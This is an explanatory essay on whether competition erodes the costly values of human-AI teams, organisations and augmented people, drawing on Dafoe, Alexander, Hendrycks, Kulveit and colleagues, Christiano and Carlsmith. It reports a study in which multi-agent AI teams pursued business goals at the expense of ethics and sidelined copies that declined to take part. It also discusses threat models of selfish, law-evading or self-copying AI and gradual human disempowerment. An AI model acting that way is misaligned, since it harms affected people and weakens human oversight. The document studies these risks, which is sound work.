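# Whether competitive pressure erodes the values of human-AI hybrid systems

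## Human-AI teams, augmented people, and what it means for their values to erode

A human-AI hybrid is any unit in which people and AI systems make decisions together. Hospitals, banks, software firms and armed forces already contain many. The people involved usually care about more than winning. A doctor wants patients to understand a diagnosis, a banker may want to treat rejected loan applicants decently, and a commander may hold fire until the target is certain. Such care takes time and money, so a rival that skips it may gain an advantage. Writers in AI governance, economics and philosophy disagree about whether market and military competition makes hybrids drop these values or replaces those hybrids with rivals that never held them.

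### Three kinds of hybrid

The smallest hybrid is a team, such as a doctor who reads a scan with the help of an AI system and then decides on the diagnosis. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats doctors and forensic experts as typical cases, and notes that a team can reach an answer that neither the human nor the AI initially proposed. Knowing the doctor and the software is therefore not enough to predict what the team will do. A team is a centaur if the human decides what to do and how to do it, and uses AI only for particular parts. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (2026), Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues use the word this way to describe some of the consultants they observed.

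A hybrid can also be a whole organisation. In an online shop, one AI system may answer routine messages and another may set prices, while staff decide disputed refunds. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) argues that in such settings, how decision rights are divided between people and machines affects coordination, accountability and collective results, and that AI in one department can change behaviour in another.

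The most intimate case is the augmented person, whose own abilities have been raised by drugs, implants or closely coupled AI. A mild, everyday example is a traveller who follows a foreign conversation through a live-translation earpiece. Someone with an implant that sharpened memory or attention would be a far stronger example.

Any of these hybrids may hold a costly value, meaning one that makes its holder less likely to win because acting on it sacrifices speed, money or force. The definition excludes any part of a value that benefits its holder enough to offset that disadvantage. For example, crash safety helps sell cars up to a point, so only the safety beyond what buyers will pay for is costly to the manufacturer.

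### Where a hybrid's values sit

A hybrid's values lie partly in the aims of its human members and partly in the trained dispositions of its AI. Developers train models to decline certain requests and to weigh harm to others, and a firm that rents such a model gets those dispositions with it. The rest of the hybrid's values lie in its rules and habits, such as requiring a second person to review a decision before it takes effect. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes that values often work only indirectly, through the routines and norms they shape. A routine can outlast the person who introduced it, and a new employee may follow it for years with no opinion about why it exists.

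Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested how much depends on this last part. They gave the same business problems to an AI model working alone and to a team of copies of that model with separate roles. One problem asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's market presence and profit margins, goals that the American mortgage lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. Across twelve tasks, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the lone model scored 2.92 points higher than the team on an ethics scale from one to seven, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded cases in which it had refused the task. The transcripts suggest that ethical constraints on the problem as a whole dropped out because each copy worked on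 only a narrow piece of it. When some copies declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

These teams contained no humans. In the consulting tasks, "ethics" meant how well a proposal followed the developer's published guidelines, as scored by an AI judge, though human raters who read 74 of the proposals found the same gap. The result still bears on hybrids because the model was the same in both conditions, so the gap came from how the work was organised. Simple review steps did not close the gap, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee that a firm will keep the value the reviewer is meant to protect.

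### Erosion and drift

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) developed the idea of value erosion from a familiar worry about races to build AI, that developers in a close race will cut corners on safety to improve performance. He generalised this to any human value that trades off against competitive performance, since intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he argued, competition could spread "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs) which lock-in bad values". He credits earlier versions of the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Age of Em* describes a world of machine minds competing at the edge of subsistence.

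Dafoe (2022) restated the condition as a trade-off between something of value and performance in a high-stakes contest, and gave an example. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the response that breaking up Facebook would undermine a key American asset. In this case, the value at stake was a competitive domestic market, and the argument against protecting it was foreign competition.

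Privacy is one of the weaker examples, because consumers often give it up willingly for cheaper or better services, and governments, which face less competition than firms do, have also taken a good deal of it. The account also covers two distinct processes, adaptation and selection. A decision-maker adapts when it changes its own conduct, sacrificing a value to keep up. Selection changes the makeup of a population as some companies or countries grow or survive at the expense of others, and it can happen without any single member changing.

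Value drift is easily confused with value erosion. The EA Forum's *Value drift*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the term for any change in the values of an individual or a community, including changes for the better. LessWrong's *Value drift*, from a forum on rationality and AI, extends it to AI systems and stresses changes that nobody intended. Here, drift means a change in what an agent pursues that the agent did not choose, whatever the cause. A nurse who grows callous after twenty years of night shifts has drifted, even if competition played no part. If a charitable hospital keeps its principles but goes bankrupt because a rival gained an advantage by doing without them, the hospital has not drifted, but its values have eroded from the sector. Drift and erosion overlap when competition changes an agent's own values.

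### The guard, the parents and the children

The claim that humans may lose a competition is ambiguous about what would be lost. To clarify this, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. Suppose that parents hire a security guard to protect their children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The guard need not love the children, and the parents could switch to a better guard without caring any less about them.

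In most jobs today, the people doing the work are also the people whose values it serves, since they work largely for their own welfare and that of their families. Carlsmith expects this to change. He thinks that at the limit of technology, AI will outcompete biological humans at almost every kind of labour. Human values could still remain competitive, because AI labour could serve human ends. For example, an AI assistant could earn money or provide protection on someone's behalf, and that person could spend the proceeds on whatever they care about. Carlsmith concedes that this picture is odd and open to many objections, but it shows that human labour could become unnecessary without human values losing their influence, so the two claims need separate evidence.

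### A lending team and four ways to lose a value

A bank team that lends to small businesses might use an AI model to score each application and draft a decision, which three loan officers then check. Unusually, before any refusal goes out, an officer calls the applicant, explains the reasons, listens to the reply and may change the decision. If the team refuses 400 applications a month and each call takes half an hour, the calls take up 200 hours, about two-fifths of the officers' working time, and delay every refusal. A rival that sends out the model's refusals directly avoids both the extra work and the delay.

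The habit is invented but plausible. In 2011, British banks set up an appeals process for small firms they had refused to lend to. In *Leave to appeal*, the process's independent reviewer, Russel Griggs (2013), counted 2,177 appeals in the first year, of which 39.5 per cent ended in a lending agreement that satisfied both sides. City AM's *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* later put the rate at 20.8 per cent, with 2,810 appeals in the first nine months of 2014. Griggs thought banks had begun to assess applications more thoroughly. Lloyds Bank still offers business customers an appeals procedure, described in *Lending appeals*, and aims to deal with 90 per cent of appeals within 15 days.

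The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumers a limited legal right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to judge their creditworthiness. They may demand an explanation, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The imaginary team goes further, because its applicants are businesses rather than consumers and do not have to ask for human intervention.

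The British figures also show that hearings recover some of their cost, because some appeals turned up loans that the bank was content to make. But firms that appeal probably have better cases than those that do not, so a team that hears everyone should expect a smaller share of its hearings to turn up such loans. That share shrinks further as first decisions improve. The remaining calls cost the bank money and change only how it treats the person it is turning down.

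The team can lose this value by changing its own conduct. Its manager sees a rival answer applicants within minutes, limits hearings to those who request one, and a year later replaces the phone call with a web form. The same officers work there and still think refused applicants deserve a hearing, and they would bring it back if the pressure eased. This is adaptation, in which the team has lost a routine but mostly kept the conviction behind it.

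Alternatively, the team keeps holding every hearing, its loans cost slightly more, and customers go elsewhere until the bank shuts the team down. Suppose the team once handled half of all refusals in its region but handles only a tenth shortly before it closes, and no other lender holds hearings. The share of refused applicants who get a hearing has fallen from 50 per cent to 10, although no lender has changed its policy. This process is selection, and it is probably harder to reverse than adaptation because the people and habits that sustained the value have scattered.

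The bank may instead replace the officer who held the value with an AI voice agent that calls each refused applicant, gives the reasons and records objections. Every refusal still formally gets a hearing, but whether the value has eroded depends on what it was. If the point was to catch facts that the scoring model missed, a good agent might do that as well as an officer. Carlsmith's separation would then hold, because the AI does the labour but the old value still directs it. If the point was that a person should answer for refusing another person, having a person do the labour was part of the value, and an AI can't supply that. In both cases, the value now depends on the AI's dispositions and the bank's rules, and no officer is on the calls to notice if they become a formality.

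Finally, the officers may stay but come to care about something else. After years of working at a screen that counts decisions per hour, an officer may sincerely regard a hearing that changes nothing as wasted time. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) describes something similar among user interface designers. AI promised them faster work but unsettled their commitment to rigour and shared responsibility, and values such as rigour and autonomy became questions about what AI was worth to them, their team or their company. This evidence is only suggestive. A designer who defends rigour in terms of efficiency may care about it as much as ever and may have chosen those terms because managers listen to them. New tools caused the change, and it is unclear how far competition was behind their arrival.

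A regulator who counted hearings across the whole market would see the number fall under both adaptation and selection, and would need each lender's records to tell which had occurred. If an AI agent replaces the officers, or the officers stop caring, the number may not change. One of these losses can also lead to another, because officers who no longer hold hearings have fewer chances to learn why hearings mattered.

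### Three views

One view is that competition erodes values that put a hybrid at a disadvantage, because rivals can use the resources it devotes to those values to win instead. Another is that hybrids can keep such values with little lasting disadvantage, because an agent with good values can copy any winning strategy (the strategy-stealing assumption) and then use the gains as it sees fit. A third is that competition often favors honesty and cooperation, because customers, partners and staff prefer those they can trust, so many values that look like a disadvantage help a hybrid compete.

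## The case that competition removes values that cost something

According to this argument, competition can wear values away even when no one is greedy or means harm. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a story about rats. A few rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more, and from then on some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. No rat ever decides that art is worthless, but after enough generations none makes it, and any sect that revives it dies out.

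Alexander thinks a garment maker in a cut-throat market is in much the same position. The owner would like to pay the workers more, and perhaps most other owners would too, but any owner who raises wages alone must raise prices and lose customers to cheaper rivals. Alexander's general principle is that when competitors all pursue one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else, those who make the sacrifice drive out those who refuse. Once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off. The process then repeats with the next thing they can sacrifice. He calls this process Moloch, after the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

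The two stories describe different processes. Selection removes the artistic rats, whereas the garment maker adapts and may still wish for better wages. Alexander also grants that competition is often too weak to remove such values completely. Spare resources and physical limits on what competitors can give up both slow the process.

### Farming, and futures that nobody chose

The spread of farming may be the largest historical case. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains that farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers could, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers ate worse and were sicker than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi argues that it was not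 a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to make such a decision together.

Assadi calls this kind of future an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The world must differ greatly, and for a long time, from the one the dominant actors would have brought about if they could have chosen beforehand. Such a future could still turn out well. The definition excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as a market that a government creates to make bread cheaper.

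Farming shows that a practice can spread even though it harms the people who adopt it, but it is weaker evidence about values. Assadi presents this reading of prehistory only as plausible, and a band that took up farming may have lost its way of life but kept many of its loyalties and beliefs.

Assadi sees two ways competition could have a permanent effect. If technology stops changing, the practices that win at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the competitors want. A chance to stop competing would then come too late, because the people or machines making the choice would already have different values. Assadi's example is a world run by digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. If the best workers among them multiplied, later generations might enjoy their work more, or be more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme version that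 Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it doesn't make them more productive.

Robin Hanson expects this second path to end, if competition continues, with descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract. They would then be close to power-maximisers, agents that want growth and resources for their own sake and have no other value to sacrifice for them. Assadi describes how the same thing could happen among settlers spreading through space, where those who use resources only to make more settlers gradually outcompete the rest.

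Hanson is fairly relaxed about competition changing values. He argues that animals with brains have competed for half a billion years and that, on average, their lives seem to have been worth living. Their values changed to suit their circumstances, and he is content for that to continue. He would not think it a terrible future if our descendants communicated mostly in text and lost interest in music. He also asks Alexander which values are supposed to stay fixed, since hardly anyone wants musical taste to stay the same forever. He worries more about a single world authority, because he thinks competition has so far been the only reliable remedy for institutional decay.

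His reassurance applies best when values change together with the creatures that hold them. It applies less well to the loan officers in the imaginary bank team, who still believe in holding hearings even though their bank has stopped.

### How fast a small cost can work

A simple model shows how long selection takes. It divides a market into keepers, who act on a costly value, and droppers, who do not. Both grow each round by reinvesting what they earn, but the value costs keepers a share *c* of their growth factor. If droppers multiply their business by 1.05 in a round and *c* is 2 per cent, keepers multiply theirs by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03. The two groups otherwise grow at the same rate, so each round multiplies the ratio of keepers' business to droppers' by 1 − *c*.

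If keepers start with 90 per cent of the market, the odds are 9 to 1. After *n* rounds the odds are 9 × 0.98ⁿ. The two groups have equal shares when this falls to 1, at *n* = ln 9 ÷ −ln 0.98, or about 109 rounds. After another 109 rounds, keepers hold 10 per cent.

How long that takes depends on the length of a round, which is the time success takes to turn into growth. A firm might expand its budget every quarter, whereas an owner of software agents could copy the profitable ones every day.

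| Cost of the value per round | Rounds from 90 per cent to parity | If a round is a quarter | If a round is a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | about 1,098 | 274 years | 3 years |
| 2 per cent | about 109 | 27 years | under 4 months |
| 20 per cent | about 10 | 2.5 years | 10 days |

The early losses are easy to overlook. When keepers have a 90 per cent share, they lose less than a fifth of a percentage point per round, compared with about half a point when the two groups are nearly equal, because selection works fastest on an evenly mixed population. In this example the keepers' business also grows by nearly 3 per cent every round, so a manager who looks only at the firm's accounts will find nothing wrong.

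Droppers can also become keepers, through persuasion, new staff or a change of law. Suppose a share *m* of them convert each round, and let *p* be the keepers' share of the market. Selection divides the droppers' share by 1 − *cp*, and conversion multiplies it by 1 − *m*. These effects cancel when *cp* = *m*, so the keepers' share settles at *m*/*c*, which is 25 per cent if *m* is 0.5 per cent and *c* is 2 per cent. At those rates, conversion also slows the fall in the keepers' share from 90 to 50 per cent, which takes about 169 rounds instead of 109. If *m* is at least as large as *c*, keepers eventually take the whole market.

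Keepers may just as well become droppers, as managers copy more successful rivals. If 1 per cent of keepers give up the value each round and no droppers convert, the two groups reach parity after about 37 rounds, or roughly nine years if each round is a quarter. Imitation could therefore remove a value from a market long before many keepers have closed down.

### What the model assumes

The cost *c* is net of any gain from keeping the value. If a reputation for fairness earns a lender more than fairness costs, *c* is negative, and by the same arithmetic lenders that stay fair take over the market.

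Values must also persist and pass to the new parts of a business as it grows. If a bank that keeps the value opens ten branches and the new staff never learn why it holds hearings, its growth does not spread the value. Firms that drop the value must be consistent too. If firms adopted and abandoned it at random, we could infer little about the next year's conduct from a good year for those that had dropped it, and the small advantages would not build up.

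The effect of competition also depends on slack, the resources a group has left after covering what it needs to survive. A group that drops a value grows faster than one that keeps it only if it invests what it saves. If its owners spend the savings on a grander head office, both groups grow at the same pace and the value survives. Assadi thinks there is a lot of slack at present, and gives nuclear power as a sign of it. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive.

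Assadi doubts that this slack will last. Wealth per person is far above subsistence and rising, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much, growth must end, and population may then catch up. Hanson calls our unusually rich period a dreamtime for the same reason. This argument depends on how populations behave centuries from now, so it does little to show that a bank or a hospital will run out of slack this decade. But competition within a single market can become fierce much sooner, even while the society around it stays rich.

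According to Assadi, rapid technological change also protects costly values, because the practices that win under one technology may be useless under the next. Selection can remove a value only if there are enough rounds between these changes. A process that takes 109 quarters will probably overlap with a new technology that changes what the value costs, but one that takes 109 days may finish before anything else changes.

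*slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply to Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", objects that the essay seems to assume entirely selfish behaviour. It suggests that niceness can win if behaviour is only 95 per cent selfish. In the model, whether a little goodwill might be enough depends on how much the value slows growth. If 2 per cent of droppers convert each round, that is enough to rescue a value that reduces growth by 2 per cent. If the value reduces growth by 10 per cent, the same conversion rate leaves keepers with a fifth of the market.

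### What AI might change

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of the conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI meets them easily. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that few people use.

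He expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has all the same options plus some illegal ones, so it should usually perform better. This holds only if customers and courts cannot tell the two agents apart, or do not punish the one that breaks the law.

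Hendrycks also points out that evolution depends much more on the number of generations than on the number of years. People need about two decades to raise a successor, but software can copy and alter itself in minutes, which shortens the rounds in the model. He thinks that AIs able to edit their own values might eventually discard everything except their own propagation. Hanson expects roughly the same of our descendants.

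In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments even if AI improved only gradually and no system tried to seize power. They say these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and, less visibly, because the institutions cannot run without human work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP. Governments need taxpayers and willing soldiers, so they have had reason to educate them and extend their rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

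AI weakens this dependence, and competition gives decision-makers a reason to let that happen. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to companies that hand decisions to AI. Governments are under similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms will stop training people for work that AI may soon take over, which makes it even harder to keep a human in the job.

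If their argument is right, *c* will not stay constant. A half-hour call to a refused applicant loses a bank few customers when every lender takes a week to decide. If rivals decide in seconds, the same call puts the bank at a serious disadvantage, even though its officers are doing what they did before. The rewards for good conduct may shrink as well, because people who have lost their wages have less money to spend at decent firms. The economy could boom and people could grow richer in absolute terms while their influence fell, much as the keepers' business grows while their share declines.

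Kulveit and colleagues warn that government intervention can move the problem elsewhere. If citizens depend on support that the state funds by taxing AI profits, the state no longer depends on them.

The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on a series of incentives, each of which could turn out weaker than they expect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption conflicts with Assadi's point that rapid change interrupts selection, but less than it seems to, because Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on adaptation. A manager can copy a rival's practice within weeks, without waiting for slower firms to fail.

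### Selection by people who know what they want

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies the conditions, since dogs vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kill aggressive animals or refuse to breed from them. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but when someone with foresight controls reproduction, the result depends on what that person wants. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

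For now, they argue, AI is domesticated in this sense. People decided to build GPT-5 as the successor to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. People also decide which systems to release or withdraw, and they will probably weed out those that look deceitful or power-seeking.

Market competition need not erode safety. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, since passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are ruinous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Some early critics of nuclear power expected competition to make reactors less safe, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition is compatible with safety only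 if consumers, regulators and liability laws favour it. They also admit that AI has more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, so regulators may struggle to repeat these successes.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some dog breeders select for viciousness, and an army might select the AI that kills most effectively. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems could go feral if they began to copy themselves without human supervision. If such systems then competed for computing power and money over many generations, they could acquire the drives that Hendrycks fears, and the danger would be grave. Even then, Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent machines would plan their own development and leave little to blind selection.

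Their objection is strong against the claim that market competition will produce power-hungry AI by default. It does less to show that hybrids will keep their values, because a value can erode without any machine becoming selfish. If a manager decides to end the hearings, a perfectly obedient AI will send out the refusals. Its obedience may even make the decision easier to carry out, since a loan officer might have protested. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers and police, who can refuse an order that an automated force would follow.

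A family that breeds placid spaniels as a hobby doesn't risk its livelihood if the neighbours breed faster dogs, but a firm choosing an AI system can lose business to competitors that choose differently. Suppose one bank picks a model that sends doubtful refusals to a human officer, and another picks a model that settles every case at once. Both choose with foresight, but if the second bank grows faster, its model spreads, and so does its preference for such models. Hendrycks responds similarly to the distinction between natural and artificial selection, arguing that people often select whatever they need to keep up.

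Firms themselves are hardly domesticated, since nobody has to approve each expansion of a profitable company the way a breeder approves a litter. Boudry and Friederich class growth without distinct acts of reproduction, such as that of empires, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, but the model of keepers and droppers requires only growth. They also note that companies borrow freely from one another, which tangles the lines of descent and weakens the comparison with biology. Such borrowing often threatens a costly value, because the habit of dropping it can spread faster than it would through selection alone.

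Whether a value survives depends partly on who ultimately does the selecting and whether they also face competition. Airline passengers risk their own lives, hear about crashes, and face no competitive penalty for choosing a careful airline. By contrast, the hearing for refused loan applicants benefits the applicants, while the bank earns its money from the people it accepts. Those customers mostly want a low rate and a quick answer, and may never learn how the bank treats the people it refuses. Foresighted buyers can protect a value they care about and can observe, but they have little reason to pay for one that benefits somebody else.

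Even passengers' influence depends on their having money to spend. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will cut people's earnings, and therefore their influence as customers, the passengers who kept aviation safe would have less say over what companies select for.

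## The case that values can be kept without losing the competition

Keepers lose ground in the model of the last section because they give something up for their value in every round. They would lose no ground if they could put off that sacrifice until the competition was over. An investor who wants to cure malaria can hold the same shares as one who wants a yacht, and nobody could tell the two apart until they spent the money. If good values affect only what people do with their winnings, nobody has a competitive reason to drop them.

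### Copying a winning strategy

The standard version of this argument comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano imagines a world where people control 99 per cent of all resources and an AI with its own goals controls the other 1 per cent. He wants to conclude that people will end up deciding how at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources are used. His argument for this comes from Jessica Taylor. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and as good at gaining influence, the hundred competitors are interchangeable. Each should then expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, which leaves people with 99 per cent.

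The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, computing power or territory, so that its owner can decide later how to use it.

"Stealing" here means copying. The name comes from a proof that the second player has no sure way to win games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a winning method, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that method. An extra mark never hurts in noughts and crosses, so both players would win, which is impossible.

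In a hybrid, the AI would do the copying, competing exactly as a ruthless rival's AI does, while the human decided how to use the gains. This resembles Carlsmith's security guard, except that the guard also earns the family's income. A bank owner who cares about struggling small firms could let the AI set rates and pick borrowers purely for profit, as any competitor would, then spend the profits on grants to the firms it turned down.

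The human has to give the right kind of instruction. In the discussion below the post, Christiano says he means something closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than an order to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. A centaur fits this description poorly because its human also decides how the work is done, and a rival's AI may make those decisions better.

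Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, doubts that people can stay in charge and remain competitive, because an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues what the user would want after careful thought. A user who fails to understand a subtle strategy, for example, may never approve copying it. Dai also complains that Christiano describes the AI as following narrow wishes, such as scheduling a meeting without inconveniencing anyone, when he argues that it is safe, but broad ones, such as gaining influence, when he argues that it can compete.

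Christiano replies that the narrow systems are only a step in training. The AI that people finally use would learn from a more capable one, whose judgement about which resources matter would be as good as any rival's. It would act on what its user would prefer on reflection, including the preference to stay in control. This would meet Dai's objection if the training worked, but the user would have little say over means and would have to trust the AI to know which strategies a wiser version of the user would accept.

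### Two funds

Two hypothetical investment funds each start with £100 million and grow by 5 per cent a year for 50 years. One belongs to people who want to help small firms, and the other to people who only want to be rich. Their AI managers use identical strategies. Both funds reach about £1,147 million, so each holds half of the total, and the first fund's owners can then spend all of its money on small firms.

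Now suppose the first fund spends an extra 1 per cent of its wealth on small firms every year. This multiplies the ratio of its wealth to its rival's by 0.99 each year, and 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. After 50 years, its share of the two funds' combined wealth is 0.605 ÷ 1.605, or about 38 per cent. If both funds grow at the same rate, that rate cancels out, so the result is the same in a boom or a slump.

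The impatient fund finishes with £694 million, £453 million less than if it had waited. Spending accounts for only about £158 million of that gap, and the rest is growth the money would have earned. Spending early may still be sensible, since a grant that saves a firm in the third year may do more good than a larger one 47 years later, but it leaves the fund with less influence.

Patience could even help altruists win. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people who want to help others, including future people, have more reason to save than those who mainly want to enjoy their money now. Altruists' share of the world's wealth could therefore grow without persuasion or coercion. But patient people may also be selfish or devoted to a misguided cause, and the most important decisions may come before altruists' savings have had time to grow.

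In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Robin Hanson argues that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is less likely to survive for decades. He concludes that anyone who really cares about the distant future should think more than other people do about how to win and which competitors to join.

Waiting also has to end at some point. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is only weak evidence about the patient fund, because many billionaires never meant to give most of their money away. Still, people who have spent 50 years growing a fund may no longer want to do anything else with it. The fund's values would then be lost to drift, even though it had kept its place in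 the competition.

Strategy-stealing looks most convincing in the settlement of space because that contest, unlike competition between banks, has a natural end. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that wanted to fill space with happy lives could expand as fast as possible and start using its resources once there was nothing left to claim. Its probes would need only a few extra instructions. If those instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years.

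### Values that cannot wait

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith listed ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He assumed that engineers could get an AI to pursue the goals its owner chooses, and asked whether good goals would still be a handicap.

Some good agents will not lie, cheat or steal to reach their goals. Carlsmith contrasts them with a paperclip maximiser, a standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The maximiser will do any of these things if that produces more paperclips. An agent that refuses to do them must refuse during the competition, when refusing puts it at a disadvantage.

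The same is true of human review. A fund can put off a grant for 50 years, but a loan officer cannot usefully hear an applicant's objections 50 years after refusing the loan. The bank owner who lets the AI act like any other lender and gives grants later still helps small firms, but has given up the hearings. A commander who wants to be certain of the target likewise has to hold fire until then. Of the failures on Carlsmith's list, this one matters most for hybrids today, because many of the values people want them to keep concern how they treat others while competing. If such a value costs a hybrid 1 per cent of its wealth a year, the hybrid is in the same position as the impatient fund and cannot choose to wait.

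Threats create a similar handicap. Forethought suggests that people with sound moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

An agent willing to use any means may still dislike what the winning strategy does, and Carlsmith mentions strategies that involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Suppose a firm wants its users to be happy, but its app earns most when it keeps them awake until three in the morning. The firm could copy its rivals and give the profits to a sleep charity, but its users would already have been harmed, and the charity would mostly help other people. Whether this counts as keeping the value depends on whether the firm cared about its own users or about the total amount of sleep. Carlsmith also warns against assuming, from the success of liberal democracies, that decent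 strategies will keep winning. That success covers about a century, and untried political systems may be more effective.

Good values may also require looking after biological humans, who are easy to hurt and take a lot of resources to protect. Carlsmith is thinking of conflicts in the distant future, but firms already face a milder version of this problem. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions has to pay them and wait while they sleep, and this disadvantage grows as its rivals replace their staff with AI.

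### The price of being careful

Other failures on the list come from the effort of maintaining values. An agent that wants its successors to share its values must spend money to ensure they do, and a rival that does not care can save that money. The bank that gave its calls to an AI voice agent already has a small version of this problem. If it wants the hearings to remain genuine, someone has to listen to a sample of the calls and correct the agent when it stops taking objections seriously. The cost will probably rise as hybrids hand more work to systems whose reasoning they cannot easily check.

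Some values may also be easier to promote than others. A lender can advertise "an answer in ten seconds" more easily than a fair hearing after a refusal. Persuasion could also defeat the division of labour that strategy-stealing relies on, in which an AI competes on a person's behalf. The person still reads the news and talks to people, so a rival that cannot beat the AI may be able to change what the person wants. Advertisers and lobbyists already try this, and it would become much more dangerous if AI grew far better at persuasion than people are at resisting it.

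Finally, a rival may gain an advantage by acting while a more careful competitor is still deciding, even if it might regret its strategy once it considered the harm. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect before settling the galaxy. A similar but much more immediate worry is that AI developers will cut corners on safety in a close race. Many reckless rivals will ruin themselves, so a careful hybrid may outlast most of them, but if there are enough of them, one may stay lucky for long enough to win.

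People can also give up their influence without being beaten. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues similarly that humanity now holds all the power, so it can lose that power only by first giving some away irreversibly, which would be a mistake if it doesn't want to. The danger may be harder to avoid than this suggests, because a bank manager who automates loan refusals to keep up with other lenders gives away some influence but may have judged the bank's position correctly.

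### Races nobody wants, and rivals who want to race

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, good agents get a fair share of the winnings, but the winnings may shrink. Suppose both funds spend 1 per cent of their wealth every year on faster trading equipment, and each purchase only cancels out the other's. After 50 years they still hold equal shares, but their combined wealth is about 40 per cent lower than if they had agreed not to buy the equipment.

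Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, meaning competition that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are one example, and another is a race to settle space, in which every civilisation might use up resources it would rather have kept, just to avoid arriving second. He distinguishes such races from failures of strategy-stealing because the remedies differ. Everyone in a negative-sum race would like it to end, so they can escape it if they find a way to trust one another's promises, and he is optimistic that better technology will help with that. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats the two problems as one. Garment makers who would all prefer to pay higher wages are in a negative-sum race, and a binding agreement to do so would suit them all.

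An agreement is no use against a competitor who does not want to stop. Carlsmith's main example is the power-maximiser, which he calls a locust. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn the whole of it to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maximiser wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would hate to burn it and has a reason to agree to a slower race. A power-maximiser has no other use for the galaxy, so it gains nothing by slowing down. Arms control likewise appeals only to those who would rather spend the money on something else.

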